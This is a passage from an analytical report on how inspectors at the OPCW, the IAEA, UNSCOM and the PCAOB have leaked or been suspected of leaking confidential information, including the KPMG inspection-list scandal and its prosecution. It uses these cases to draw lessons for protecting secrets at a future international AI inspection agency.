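Now suppose a former inspector tells her new employer, a chemical manufacturer, the temperature at which a competitor's catalyst works best. She leaves no draft, email or drive behind, and her employer has a strong reason to keep quiet. The competitor may notice only that its rival's product has improved. The Director-General would have to investigate only if specific facts pointed to a violation or a member country alleged a breach, and a government unaware of the leak would have no reason to allege one. The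 absence of any known leak of this kind in this affair is therefore very weak evidence about how often former inspectors share process data.

The available sanctions would also deter her less. Whelan and Henderson cared about their standing as OPCW experts, and Whelan spent years fighting his censure. Someone whose new salary depends on what she remembers has less reason to fear a reprimand from her old employer or a ban on returning to a job she had to leave after seven years anyway.

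If the OPCW did uncover such a leak, it would need help from the country where the receiving company is based. Under OPCW policy, that country may have to take legal action when a company has gained from a breach. But its government may be reluctant to punish a domestic firm for acquiring a foreign competitor's methods, particularly if the methods have military uses.

Governments may also want the information, and a former inspector is only one possible source. In April 2018, the same month as the Douma attack, the Dutch authorities caught four Russian intelligence agents trying to break into the OPCW's wireless network from a car park next to its headquarters. Al-Bab recounts that a day later Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, read aloud from a confidential laboratory report on the poisoning in Britain of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter. Lavrov suggested that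 the real poison was BZ, an incapacitating chemical mentioned in the report. The OPCW then had to explain publicly that the BZ came from a control sample it had used to check the laboratory's work.

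## Nuclear and Iraq inspectors: when governments want what inspectors know

The Russian agents in the car park were trying to get the OPCW's information from outside. A government can get such information more easily when an inspector is its own citizen, and more easily still when it pays her salary. Two inspectorates handled this risk very differently. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), based in Vienna, employs inspectors to check that countries do not turn nuclear material from power stations and research reactors into weapons. The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), which hunted for banned weapons in Iraq between 1991 and 1998, relied heavily on experts whom governments lent to it.

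### The rules for IAEA inspectors

Article VII of the IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty, forbids the Director General and staff from disclosing any industrial secret or other confidential information they learn in their work. It also forbids them from seeking or receiving instructions from anyone outside the agency. An inspector who accepts an order from her home government to report on a visit therefore breaks the Statute even if she never reports anything.

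The IAEA's staff regulations, which its Board of Governors first approved in 1957 according to *The Provisional Staff Regulations of the Agency* (1975), extend the secrecy duty beyond employment. The obligations "shall not cease upon separation from the Secretariat", and the sentence sets no time limit. Another regulation bars serving staff from taking pay, gifts or honours from any government without the Director General's approval, which he may give only in exceptional cases. Because this rule doesn't cover former staff, an inspector can start work at her country's energy ministry the day after she leaves Vienna, but she must keep the agency's confidential information from her colleagues there for the rest of her life.

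The agency itself has a matching duty to the countries it inspects. Its standard safeguards agreement, a 1970 model known as INFCIRC/153, requires the IAEA to take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets. The agency may not pass information from inspections to any country, organisation or person, with two main exceptions. It may give specific information to the Board of Governors and to staff who need it for their safeguards work, but only as far as the agency's task requires. It may also publish summaries about nuclear material if the Board decides to and the countries concerned agree.

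The Board's members are governments, so some of what inspectors find reaches governments legally. In a 1983 booklet on safeguards, the IAEA said that all Board papers and records of proceedings went to every member country, of which there were then 111. A foreign ministry that wants to know whether another country's uranium accounts balance can often find out from a Board paper. It would need an inspector to learn details the Board does not see, such as how a plant is laid out or which step its engineers have had trouble with.

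The standard agreement limits those details too. A country can ask the agency to examine its most sensitive design information on the country's own premises, so that no copy goes to Vienna. It can also ask for a "black box", which Fischer, Szasz and Goldblat describe as a zone around a commercially sensitive part of a plant that routine inspections normally leave out. Inspectors account for the nuclear material that enters and leaves the zone, and those who have never been inside cannot describe the machinery to anyone.

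### Refusing an inspector

Under the standard agreement, the IAEA also needs a country's consent before assigning an inspector to it. The country may object when the agency proposes a name or at any time afterwards, and the agency must then propose somebody else. If repeated refusals hinder inspections, the Director General can take the matter to the Board.

The 1983 booklet reports that some countries had used this right to refuse all inspectors of particular nationalities, while others had tried to limit how many inspectors the agency could assign to them. The Director General had never formally referred a repeated refusal to the Board. The agency's staff tried persuasion instead, which resolved some cases but not others.

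These refusals reduced the agency's flexibility, which was already limited. In 1981 it carried out only about 54% of the routine inspection work it had agreed with countries, mainly because it was short of money. Nationality bans might be even harder for an AI agency to manage. If most people able to test advanced models came from the United States, Britain and China, and the countries with leading developers refused one another's citizens, the agency might have few qualified people left to send.

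A country's right to refuse an inspector protects its secrets only before she visits. The country can block someone who seems likely to return to a rival's weapons laboratory, but if she has already toured the plant, withdrawing consent only prevents a second tour. Nationality is also a crude guide to this risk, since an inspector from a neutral country can sell a secret to anyone.

Two other rules in the booklet affect what a home government could gain from its inspectors. No IAEA inspector may inspect her own country, and at least two inspectors of different nationalities visit the more important facilities. The first rule keeps inspectors from favoring their compatriots, but it also means that everything an inspector learns on a visit concerns a foreign country, which is what her own government is most likely to lack knowledge about. Euratom, the European nuclear body, has allowed inspectors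 to work in their own countries.

### Japan's demand and the 1998 statement

Governments worried about industrial espionage before the Non-Proliferation Treaty's inspection system existed. In 1967, Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community objected to a draft of the treaty under which only countries without nuclear weapons would have to accept inspections of all their civil nuclear plants. Foreign inspectors would inspect Japanese and West German plants, while competitors in the United States and Britain could keep theirs closed.

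Japan pressed for especially strict non-disclosure rules for inspectors, according to Baker (2023) in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. Baker finds that countries with a technical lead in an industry seemed particularly concerned. In April 1970 the Board set up a committee to draft the standard agreement, which came to include the secrecy clauses. Ungerer, West Germany's representative in Vienna, called the drafting difficult. The United States and Britain also volunteered to accept inspections of their own civilian plants, and Baker writes that such offers were reportedly critical in calming the fear of commercial disadvantage. The offers exposed American and British competitors to the same risk of inspectors taking secrets, though they did not reduce that risk for anyone else.

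In the 1990s the IAEA gained wider powers to look for undeclared nuclear work. A 1997 statement reproduced by the Acronym Institute acknowledged that some of the new measures were sensitive and said the agency was updating its protection of commercial and technological secrets. *The Evolution of IAEA Safeguards* (IAEA, 1998) reported that the agency knew of no "substantiated case of such a disclosure" despite the large amount of information it had handled since 1970, and that no government under inspection had complained of one.

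### Iran's accusations

The agency made that statement 28 years ago, and the part about complaints no longer holds. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Vows Legal Action over IAEA Confidential Report Leak* reports that Iran's ambassador in Vienna, Kazem Gharibabadi, threatened legal action after an IAEA report reached Western media. He also said that Iran's objections over confidentiality went back more than two decades. In October 2021 an Iranian spokesman complained that the IAEA's reports were too detailed, according to an article by Iran's state news agency that quotes Article VII (IRNA, 2021).

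A much graver accusation followed in 2025, after Israel attacked Iran on June 13, killing senior military leaders and striking the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran alleged that the IAEA had shared details of Iranian nuclear facilities with Israel and the United States, helping them to strike. Fair Observer's *Iran Demands IAEA to Answer for Its Alleged Security Blunder* (2025) treats the allegation as unproven.

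Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, called such claims "lies" in November 2025. He told reporters that the attacked sites were publicly well known, as was much of what went on inside them, according to The Jerusalem Post. Some Israeli officials found the accusation ironic, because the Mossad, Israel's intelligence service, raided Iran's nuclear archive in 2018 and gave the IAEA much of what it knows about the programme. Grossi's answer is persuasive about the locations of large plants, which anyone could find on a map, but weaker on finer details, such as which room held which equipment, because outsiders cannot tell who knew those details or how they learned them.

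Iran also had reason to attack the agency's reputation. The Jerusalem Post reported that days before the war, as Iran faced likely condemnation by the Board, it leaked material, possibly hacked, in a personal attack on Grossi and Israel's representative to the IAEA. IMNA's *Iran Protests Grossi’s Disclosure of Sensitive Nuclear Information* reports that Iran's mission in Vienna has separately accused Grossi of revealing protected information by speaking in public about where Iran's nuclear material was. That complaint concerns a serving official, and whether his remarks broke the rules depends on what was already known.

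On June 9, 2025, IAEA director Grossi accused Iran of having secretly obtained and analysed confidential agency documents several years earlier. Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (2025) reports that the agency had cited "conclusive evidence" in a report to member countries. Iran could have got such documents by hacking, from an employee, or from another government that held copies. Channel 8's *Tehran Publishes Leaked Data, Claims Israel Monitored UN Nuclear Watchdog* reports that Iran in turn claimed Israel had been monitoring the agency. If both accusations are true, a country's secrets could leave the agency without any inspector breaking her promise of secrecy.

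### How much a clean record proves

None of these accusations identifies a former inspector who took secrets home. Former inspectors may have kept quiet, or they may have talked without anyone noticing. Which is more plausible depends on how often leaks are discovered.

If 13 inspectors had leaked over the years and the agency could expect to substantiate one leak in twenty, the chance of a record with no substantiated case would be 0.95 to the power of 13, or about 51%. If the agency could expect to substantiate half of all leaks, the chance would be only about one in 8,000. A clean record is therefore strong evidence against that many leaks if the agency can substantiate half of them, but very weak evidence if it can substantiate only one in twenty.

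A breach is likely to be detected if a document appears in a newspaper. But a former inspector's conversation with an engineer at her country's enrichment laboratory must be as hard to detect as a former OPCW inspector telling a new employer about a rival's catalyst. The 1998 statement, and the absence of complaints before it, are therefore fair evidence that inspectors did not publish secrets but poor evidence about what they told their own governments.

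Outsiders have had little chance to check the IAEA's reports on its own conduct, because these relied on files that nobody else could see. McIntosh and Burr, in *International Atomic Energy Agency Lacks Transparency, Observers and Researchers Say*, found that the agency had no formal system for requesting its records and had kept even its transparency policy secret for 19 years. Some papers that researchers could read in American and British archives remained closed to them in Vienna.

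The record may also be good because inspectors had little worth leaking. Much of their work is counting, weighing and checking seals. Baker notes that countries have verified nuclear agreements without giving inspectors much of the valuable research behind centrifuges, missiles and bombers, and considers it unclear whether AI inspection could work the same way. An inspector who must judge whether a developer's training methods are safe has to learn something about those methods. If AI inspectors need to learn more of the valuable research than nuclear inspectors did, the IAEA's experience will make AI inspection look safer for developers than it is.

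### Inspectors on loan in Iraq

UNSCOM needed intelligence because it had to find weapons that Iraq was hiding. In 1983, the IAEA had no access to national intelligence services and no right to search a country for undeclared sites. After the 1991 Gulf War revealed that Iraq had nearly built a nuclear weapon while under IAEA inspection, governments began to want inspectors who could act on secret tips. UNSCOM went furthest in using such tips, and many of the people who could handle them already worked for governments.

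A lent expert remains an employee of her government, which pays her, decides on her next promotion and expects her back when the assignment ends. An IAEA inspector, by contrast, needs special permission to take money from a government. Suppose a missile engineer from a national defence laboratory spends six months with UNSCOM. She will probably never again meet the UN official who told her to keep secrets, but her laboratory manager has known her for years and will write her next appraisal.

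Some team members were intelligence officers. David Kay, an American who had led nuclear inspections in Iraq, told USA Today that he had taken the first British and French intelligence officers into the country. The World Socialist Web Site (1999), a far-left outlet hostile to the inspections, quotes his remark, but Kay was describing his own conduct and had no obvious reason to invent it.

Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* and Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* followed the early 1999 reports of American spying.

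| Reported activity | Where the report came from | Official response |
|---|---|---|
| The United States supplied aerial photographs and installed equipment to intercept coded radio traffic of Iraq's security services | Press reports, January 1999 | The Clinton administration confirmed it and said UNSCOM had asked for the help |
| The United States gave UNSCOM's leaders the intercepts relevant to disarmament and kept other material | The Washington Post, January 8 | Officials said the other material came in the course of helping UNSCOM |
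| The information helped the United States choose targets for its air strikes in December 1998 | The Washington Post and The Boston Globe, January 6, citing sources in UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan's office | The administration confirmed the interception but not this use of it |
| American technicians hid antennas in equipment that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's cameras, and intercepted messages between Iraqi commanders | The Washington Post, March 2, citing American officials | The White House and State Department declined to comment; Annan and both heads of UNSCOM denied knowing of it |

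The administration pointed out that UN resolutions called on countries to help UNSCOM with intelligence. It also blamed Iraq, because the same security services hid the weapons and guarded Saddam Hussein. The second argument has some force, since a recording of a guard discussing a hidden crate might also reveal where Saddam was sleeping. No rule about topics could have kept that information out of the recording, so what mattered was that the United States kept the full version.

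The hidden antennas are harder to defend because, according to Springer, the operation was unrelated to UNSCOM's search for weapons and UNSCOM did not know about it. If the report is right, no UNSCOM secrecy agreement could have prevented the leak, because the technicians were following their own government's orders.

The Boston Globe quoted UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, rejecting the charge of spying: "Are we spies? Absolutely not." The Washington Post reported that Annan, according to his confidants, had what he considered convincing evidence that inspectors helped to collect the intelligence. The Institute for Public Accuracy included both reports in a collection. Both men could have been sincere, since an inspector who installs a receiver to find hidden weapons may not think of herself as a spy, even if her government uses the recordings for something else.

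### Scott Ritter's account

Scott Ritter, an American, became the best-known witness after he resigned from UNSCOM in August 1998. He recalled in Yale-UN Oral History's *Scott Ritter* (1998) that he had joined it in September 1991, just after leaving active service as a Marine Corps intelligence officer. In February 1999 he alleged that the CIA had worked closely with UNSCOM as early as 1992. He also accused the United States of placing spies on inspection teams, a charge he expanded on in a forthcoming book, according to IPS's *No Signs of Thaw on Iraq* (1999).

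Ritter had arranged some of the eavesdropping himself. Time reported that he travelled to Israel and persuaded the Mossad to provide scanners that could pick up the radios and mobile phones of Iraqi security units. Inspectors carried them around Iraq in backpacks. By the end of 1997, Butler and his colleagues feared what would happen if the Iraqis searched a team and found the devices. By then, the intercepts were also coming in faster than UNSCOM could handle them.

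The United States then took over. Ritter told Vest and Madsen (1999) that the United States ran the operation but a foreigner had to operate the equipment, and that only international staff with American security clearances could take part. Vest and Madsen add that the eavesdropping agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand share clearances, so an operator from one of those countries could qualify. That operator would have worked for the UN while holding a clearance that a national government could withdraw.

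Ritter was defending his own conduct as well as criticising Washington's. The FBI was looking into whether he had passed American secrets to Israel, and he replied in a talk at The Washington Institute that he had handled intelligence as UNSCOM's chairman instructed. But the central parts of his account do not depend on his word, because the administration confirmed the interception and Kay separately confirmed the presence of intelligence officers. Ritter objected to who controlled the listening, not to the use of intelligence itself. He was also not sympathetic to Iraq at the time. *The Lessons and Legacy of UNSCOM*, in Arms Control Today, recounts that he had resigned while accusing American policymakers of contributing to Iraqi defiance.

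Ritter's own departure shows how differently governments treat their own secrets and an inspectorate's. He discussed UNSCOM's methods openly in interviews and books, including *Iraq Confidential*, the subject of Democracy Now!'s *Scott Ritter on the Untold Story* (2005). The FBI inquiry concerned information belonging to the United States. The inspectors had intercepted Iraq's communications, but Iraq had no comparable investigator to turn to.

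### What happened to access

Iraq banned inspections on August 5, 1998, and monitoring on October 31. The UN withdrew its staff just before the American and British air strikes that December. The spying reports in the table came later, so they did not cause the inspectors' departure. Iraq said it would discuss the inspectors' return only if economic sanctions ended.

The reports did make it harder for inspectors to return, and they gave governments that wanted to block inspections for other reasons a respectable argument for doing so. *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections* (Crossette, 1999), published two days after the first articles, described officials and diplomats who doubted that the inspection system would survive. Some also feared for other UN disarmament work. Butler announced in February that he would not seek another term. Russia called for UNSCOM's abolition,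 and in December 1999 the Security Council replaced it with a new commission. *The Case for Iraq's Qualitative Disarmament* (Ritter, 2000) noted that six months later no inspector had returned to Iraq.

In March 1999 a UN panel recommended that UNSCOM use UN employees wherever possible instead of experts on loan. It also recommended that UNSCOM use monitoring only to carry out Security Council resolutions. Of the panel's 20 members, 14 came from UNSCOM or the IAEA, so the advice came largely from inspectors. The panel also wanted inspections to become, if anything, more intrusive.

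### The official who goes home

When a lent official finishes her assignment, she returns to her old government job, where a colleague can ask how it went, so her government does not need to recruit her. A debriefing may be a normal part of the job, and she may feel that refusing to answer would be disloyal. Nothing alerts the inspectorate or the country she inspected, because she is not paid for the information and has no suspicious new employer.

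Cooling-off periods are little help when an inspector on loan from a government returns to her old job there, because they only restrict new jobs. An inspectorate could ask the government to keep her away from related work for a year, but would have to trust it to comply. Criminal law is also little help if she shares confidential information with that government. Even a country with strict laws against economic espionage relies on its prosecutors to bring a case, and hers work for the government that received the information.

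When an agency employs inspectors directly, as the UN panel advised, their home governments no longer pay them or hold jobs open for them. But an IAEA inspector who later joins a national laboratory can still tell a colleague there what she learned, although she has at least worked for the agency rather than her government, and her duty of secrecy continues after she leaves. An international AI agency that borrowed staff from national intelligence services would be closer to UNSCOM than to the IAEA. A foreign developer would have good reason to assume that whatever a borrowed tester remembered would reach the government that lent her.

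The United States and Russia have long made that assumption about each other. Under their nuclear arms treaties, each side's inspectors openly work for their own government and are expected to report to it. The two countries therefore concentrated on limiting what inspectors could see. During New START inspections, Baker explains, the host opened the front end of a missile but draped a soft cover over the warheads, so that inspectors could count them without learning their design.

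## Audit inspectors who took inspection plans to KPMG

In a case from American accounting, inspectors took secrets to a company they had inspected, which no inspector in the weapons cases had done. Two of the accused went to trial, so others had to explain under oath what they took and how they used it.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit companies listed on US stock markets. Congress created it in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US securities regulator, oversees it. Every year PCAOB inspectors choose a sample of each large firm's audits and examine the workpapers, the files in which auditors record what they checked and concluded. The PCAOB keeps its choices secret until shortly before an inspection so the firm cannot improve the files first. The PCAOB's reports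 are one of the few objective measures of how well the largest firms perform, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026).

KPMG, one of the four largest firms, was doing badly on that measure. The SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), an order whose facts KPMG admitted, reports that the PCAOB found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits it inspected in 2013, or 46%, up from 34% a year earlier. The order's findings do not bind the individuals it names, two of whom fought criminal charges at trial. The failure rate reached 54% in 2014, according to *How Accountants Took Washington’s Revolving Door to a Criminal Extreme*, an investigation by the watchdog group POGO that drew on the trial testimony. At a meeting that December, the PCAOB's board rebuked KPMG's leaders. Thomas Whittle, the partner who oversaw the firm's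 inspections, remembered the meeting as "sort of a punch in the gut".

### Brian Sweet's hard drive

Whittle planned to improve the results partly by hiring Brian Sweet, an associate director at the PCAOB who had helped inspect KPMG. Sweet's pay rose from about $240,000 to $525,000. Before he left the PCAOB in April 2015, he copied material from an internal database to his office computer, thinking it would help him. On his last day he moved everything on the computer to a personal hard drive. He also kept paper documents.

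The files included the list of KPMG audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect in 2015 and the topics each inspection would focus on. Sweet also had inspection manuals, draft comments on audits and the criteria for choosing which audits to inspect.

Sweet's new colleagues began asking him questions at lunch on his first day. Sweet testified that David Middendorf, who ran KPMG's national office, asked about particular clients and told him the next day to remember where his paycheck came from. Middendorf testified that he asked Sweet to share only what he was allowed to. By the end of the week, Whittle had the complete inspection list and had forwarded it to Middendorf.

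The list came too late for KPMG to change most of the 2015 files, because the firm had already locked the workpapers for all but two of the audits. Sweet told some of the partners why the PCAOB had chosen their audits, which helped them prepare answers for the inspectors. He also gave the selection criteria to a consultant whom KPMG had hired to predict the PCAOB's 2016 choices.

Whittle and Sweet both testified that Whittle told Sweet he was most valuable when he first arrived, because the PCAOB would change its staff and take up new issues. A cooling-off period depends on inside knowledge losing value in this way. Sweet joined KPMG within weeks of leaving the PCAOB, while much of the 2015 list was still secret.

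In one episode, a former inspector used an inspected firm's failures to help a competitor try to win business, which is closer to what worries AI developers than the sharing of inspection lists. In April 2016 a KPMG partner was preparing to bid for the audit of a Spanish bank. Sweet sent the partner confidential PCAOB comments on a different firm's audit of another Spanish bank. The comments described specific ways in which that firm had failed to test the bank's loan losses. The SEC's order does not state whether they affected the bid.

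### Cynthia Holder's job search

Sweet's friend Cynthia Holder, who led inspections at the PCAOB, wanted to follow him to KPMG. Eight days after he started there, he asked her for a confidential document he had written in his old job. She sent it from her personal email account under the subject line "Anonymous Email", with a smiley face as the only text.

About two weeks later, Holder told the PCAOB's ethics staff that she had withdrawn from all KPMG work because she was seeking a job there. But on June 17 she told Sweet that the PCAOB had cancelled a planned inspection of a KPMG client. *Former PCAOB Inspections Leader And KPMG Executive Director Sentenced*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, states that Holder kept working on KPMG inspections during her job search. Sweet testified that she once phoned him to ask whether to report a possible problem in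 a KPMG audit, and that he advised her not to. She joined KPMG in August and, he said, brought confidential records with her.

Both inspectors almost certainly knew the rules, because PCAOB staff must certify that they comply with its ethics code, which forbids them to disclose confidential information or use it for private gain. The SEC's *In the Matter of Cynthia Holder, CPA* (2019) explains that the certification states that these duties continue after staff leave. Both inspectors broke the duty of secrecy after leaving. Holder also made her first disclosure before she left, when the prospect of a job already gave her a reason to help.

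KPMG asked Sweet to suggest other PCAOB staff it might hire, and he estimated that this led to ten or more recruits. He testified that one person sent him a résumé and then treated KPMG leniently in an inspection.

### The secret re-reviews

Jeffrey Wada, another inspections leader, stayed at the PCAOB, where he was inspecting a different firm. In early March 2016 he learned that he had not been promoted. On March 28, according to the SEC, he phoned Holder and read her the names of 13 KPMG clients whose audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. Sweet testified that Wada had found them by opening the KPMG team's schedule in the PCAOB's inspection database. Wada had no work on KPMG at the time, so the database would have blocked him if it had enforced a need-to-know rule.

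When the call came, KPMG had already issued its opinions on these clients' accounts but was still within the 45 days after each opinion that auditing standards allowed for assembling the final file. During that time its staff could still change the workpapers without drawing attention.

Middendorf, Whittle and another partner, David Britt, agreed to have colleagues re-examine the audits of seven banks on the list. All seven were already in an internal programme that monitored how auditors tested loan-loss allowances, which are banks' estimates of what they will lose on bad loans. Britt told colleagues that the new work was routine and covered all 35 banks in the programme. Sweet, Holder and others then read the seven files and proposed changes, and the audit teams decided which to adopt. Sweet recalled that Whittle insisted on a "circle of trust" so that only a few people would know the real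 reason for the work.

Prosecutors said that KPMG tidied its records and in some cases did audit work it should have done before issuing its opinion. According to Sweet, one re-review uncovered such serious problems that KPMG changed its conclusion about the audit. The firm then deterred the PCAOB from inspecting that audit by pointing out the problems itself. Some of the bank audits may have improved, but inspectors use a sample to judge the audits they don't see, and KPMG had no reason to give those the same attention.

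The re-reviews appear to have worked very well. KPMG's 2016 results contained no criticism of how it audited general loan-loss allowances, which had been a familiar weakness. The PCAOB was so impressed by two of the re-reviewed audits that it wanted to study what had made them good. After the scheme came to light, the PCAOB inspected the audits of ten other banks instead and found deficiencies in the work on loan-loss allowances for six.

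If each of the seven re-reviewed audits also had a 60% chance of such a deficiency, the chance of all seven passing would be 0.4 to the power of 7, or about one in 600. This comparison is rough because the clean results concerned only general allowances and the replacement banks may have differed from the originals. Still, Whittle worried that without another list the deficiencies would return and be hard to explain.

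### The partner who reported it

The SEC found that in January 2017 Wada gave Holder a preliminary list of inspections for the new year and sent her his résumé. In early February he passed on 47 ticker symbols, which she took to be the final selection and which he called the "grocery list" in a text message. The audits were still under way, so KPMG could have changed far more in them than the year before. The SEC quotes Middendorf as replying that the information was "too good not to use".

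Sweet then warned several partners whose audits were on the list. One of them suspected that the firm had obtained confidential information and reported it to her supervisor. The report reached KPMG's lawyers, and the firm informed the PCAOB. Sweet and Holder agreed to tell the lawyers that the list had arrived by post from an unknown sender. Holder deleted text messages, and Sweet burned evidence on his backyard barbecue.

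The PCAOB had missed the scheme for 21 months. It later found that Scott Marcello, who ran KPMG's audit business, learned in early 2016 that his staff held confidential PCAOB information but did not take appropriate action. The scheme ended because one partner objected, and she had the chance to object only because KPMG could not fully use the list without alerting the people who ran the audits.

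### Charges and penalties

Prosecutors and the SEC both announced charges against six people on January 22, 2018. The table shows what happened to each of them. An SEC bar stops someone from practising before the commission as an accountant.

| Person | Employer | Criminal case | SEC case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweet | PCAOB, then KPMG | Guilty plea; court later threw out the conviction | Bar, January 2018 |
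| Holder | PCAOB, then KPMG | Guilty plea; served eight months; court threw out the conviction in March 2024 | Bar, November 2019 |
| Wada | PCAOB | Guilty verdict and nine-month sentence in 2019; bail pending appeal; case dismissed | Suspension, January 2020; main case dismissed, June 2023 |
| Middendorf | KPMG | Guilty verdict and sentence of a year and a day in 2019; bail pending appeal; case dismissed | Suspension, January 2020; main case dismissed, June 2023 |
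| Whittle | KPMG | Guilty plea; court later threw out the conviction | Bar, July 2021 |
| Britt | KPMG | Guilty plea; court threw out the conviction in January 2024 | Bar, July 2021 |

KPMG paid the SEC $50 million in June 2019. The SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019) says the penalty covered both the leaks and cheating by auditors on internal training exams. California's accountancy board fined the firm another $1.3 million, according to Compliance Week's *All Jeffrey Wada articles*. In April 2022 the PCAOB (2022) censured Marcello for failing to supervise his staff and fined him $100,000, its largest fine on an individual in a settled case. He neither admitted nor denied the findings.

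### Whether an inspection list is property

The criminal case depended mainly on the federal wire fraud statute, which covers schemes to obtain "money or property" by deception. Before trial, the defendants argued that the inspection lists were neither. Judge J. Paul Oetken rejected the argument on July 17, 2018, reasoning that the lists were "something of value" to the PCAOB, which had spent time and resources on them.

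On March 11, 2019, the jury convicted Middendorf and Wada on every wire fraud charge against them. It acquitted them of conspiring to defraud the SEC, the only charge that did not require prosecutors to prove a scheme to obtain property. Both men appealed.

The Supreme Court then changed the law in *Kelly v. United States* (2020), a case about New Jersey officials who had taken away two of a town's three access lanes to the George Washington Bridge. They wanted to punish the town's mayor for not endorsing the governor, and they pretended that the closure was a traffic study. The court held that this was not property fraud. The officials had corruptly changed a regulatory decision about who could use the lanes, but they had not tried to take the lanes or any money from the bridge's owner, and the staff time they wasted was only a by-product.

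*Kelly* concerned a decision that officials had distorted, and it left open whether advance knowledge of a regulator's decision could be property. That question arose in the case of David Blaszczak, who had left the agency that runs the main US public health insurance programmes and become a consultant to hedge funds. An employee still at the agency gave him confidential information about planned changes to its payments for treatments, and his clients used it to trade shares in the affected companies.

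The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, first upheld the convictions. After the Supreme Court told it to reconsider in light of *Kelly*, it reversed itself in *USA v. Blaszczak* on December 27, 2022. The majority observed that the agency does not sell anything, that a leak does not directly cost it money, and that it still controls its planned rule afterward and can change, delay or abandon it. One of the three judges dissented and would have upheld the convictions.

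Prosecutors conceded the KPMG case on July 31, 2023, in the Second Circuit's *Motion Information Statement*. They accepted that the evidence had not shown that the inspection lists were property, because the information had value only in the "exercise of regulatory power". The PCAOB's spending on the lists did not support the case either, because nobody had set out to obtain its staff's labour. The appeals court sent the case back for dismissal on December 5, 2023, according to King & Spalding's *Second Circuit Remands Appeals of Former PCAOB Inspection Leader* (2023).

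"Mr. Wada committed no crime, and should never have been prosecuted," his lawyer told Rollins (2023), in *2nd Circ. Drops Fraud Charges Against Ex-KPMG Exec*. The prosecutors' concession about the meaning of "property" supports that claim on wire fraud, and the jury had acquitted Wada of the other charge. But the prosecutors did not withdraw their account of who passed the lists to whom.

The defendants who had pleaded guilty then asked the district court for the same relief. The United States had deported one of them, Britt, after his plea, and he was living in Australia, according to Going Concern's *Turns Out the Secret PCAOB Inspection List Isn’t Intangible Property*. On January 16, 2024, Judge Oetken threw out Britt's conviction and his removal order. Holder, who had already served her sentence, had also pleaded guilty to conspiring to defraud the SEC, a charge that the ruling on property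 did not affect. Oetken threw out that conviction too, because he did not think she should be worse off than her co-defendants for pleading guilty, according to Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024).

### The civil sanctions that survived

The SEC's bars on Sweet, Holder, Whittle and Britt are based on breaches of the PCAOB's ethics code and its integrity rule. Neither the code nor the rule requires the information to be property, so the failure of the criminal case did not undermine the bars. All four had settled with the SEC. KPMG's settlement is also based on the integrity rule.

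The SEC dropped its main case against Middendorf and Wada, who had not settled, for an unrelated reason. Its enforcement staff had been able to open files meant for the staff who helped judge cases. On June 2, 2023, eight weeks before the prosecutors' concession, the SEC dismissed the affected cases in which it had not yet issued a final order (Cosgrove, 2023). It had separately suspended both men in January 2020 because of their convictions. Those convictions no longer stand, but the docket in the SEC's *Administrative Proceeding File No. 3-18346* lists no order lifting the suspensions.

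Holder went to prison and remains barred, but the SEC never ruled on the conduct of Wada, whom it had accused of giving her the lists. Discipline under an agency's own rules held up better than prosecution under the fraud statute, though mainly against people who chose to settle.

### What would count as property at an AI agency

A list of the models an AI agency plans to test, with dates and questions, would closely resemble the PCAOB's list. If a departing inspector gave it to a developer, American prosecutors would face the same objection, that its only value to the agency is in regulating. The Justice Department's position, as quoted by the Second Circuit, is that government information must typically have economic value in the agency's own hands to be property. Even a test that cost millions of dollars to write might not qualify, because the PCAOB had also spent money on its selections.

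Prosecutors might compare the test questions to the names of drug informants. In 1979, the same appeals court treated those names as a "thing of value" under a law against taking government property, because leaking them would endanger the informants and let suspects hide evidence. A leaked AI test similarly lets a developer hide a dangerous ability. But the PCAOB's list let KPMG hide poor audits, and the government still gave up that case.

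A private evaluator that charges for its tests would have a better argument that its unused questions are property, because they are part of what it sells. Being private would not be enough, since the PCAOB is a private nonprofit corporation and prosecutors still conceded that its inspection plans were not property.

A developer's training method is a different case. In *Carpenter v. United States* (1987), the Supreme Court treated a newspaper publisher's confidential information as its property because the publisher had spent money gathering it to sell. A developer that has spent $100 million finding a training method also has a commercial interest in keeping it secret. If an inspector took the method to a rival, prosecutors could name the developer as the victim instead of the agency.

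Even so, a conviction would not be certain. The journalist in *Carpenter* had deceived the publisher he worked for, but an inspector works for the agency and may have promised secrecy only to it. Prosecutors might have to show that she cheated the developer as well as the agency. A trade-secret charge may be more direct.

They also need to name the right owner. An employee of the US agency that insures bank deposits took documents describing how four banks could be wound up in a crisis, and prosecutors charged her with stealing government property. A jury convicted her, but the trial judge acquitted her, and the government dropped its appeal after *Kelly*. An AI agency's file on a developer would probably mix that company's secrets with the agency's own plans and judgements. Under this reading of the law, leaking some pages of the file could be a property crime while leaking others might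 not be.

When an inspector and a developer work together against a federal agency, prosecutors can still charge them with conspiracy to defraud the United States, because that offence does not require property. The KPMG jury's acquittals show that this charge is not an easy substitute. Legislators could avoid the difficulty by making it a specific offence to disclose or use an AI agency's inspection plan, whatever the plan is worth.

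### Do firms gain from hiring inspectors?

Most people who moved from the PCAOB to audit firms have not been accused of theft. In November 2019, POGO found more than 160 people at the four largest firms whose online profiles listed earlier work at the PCAOB. They may know a lot that is useful and legitimate to use, such as what a well-documented audit looks like.

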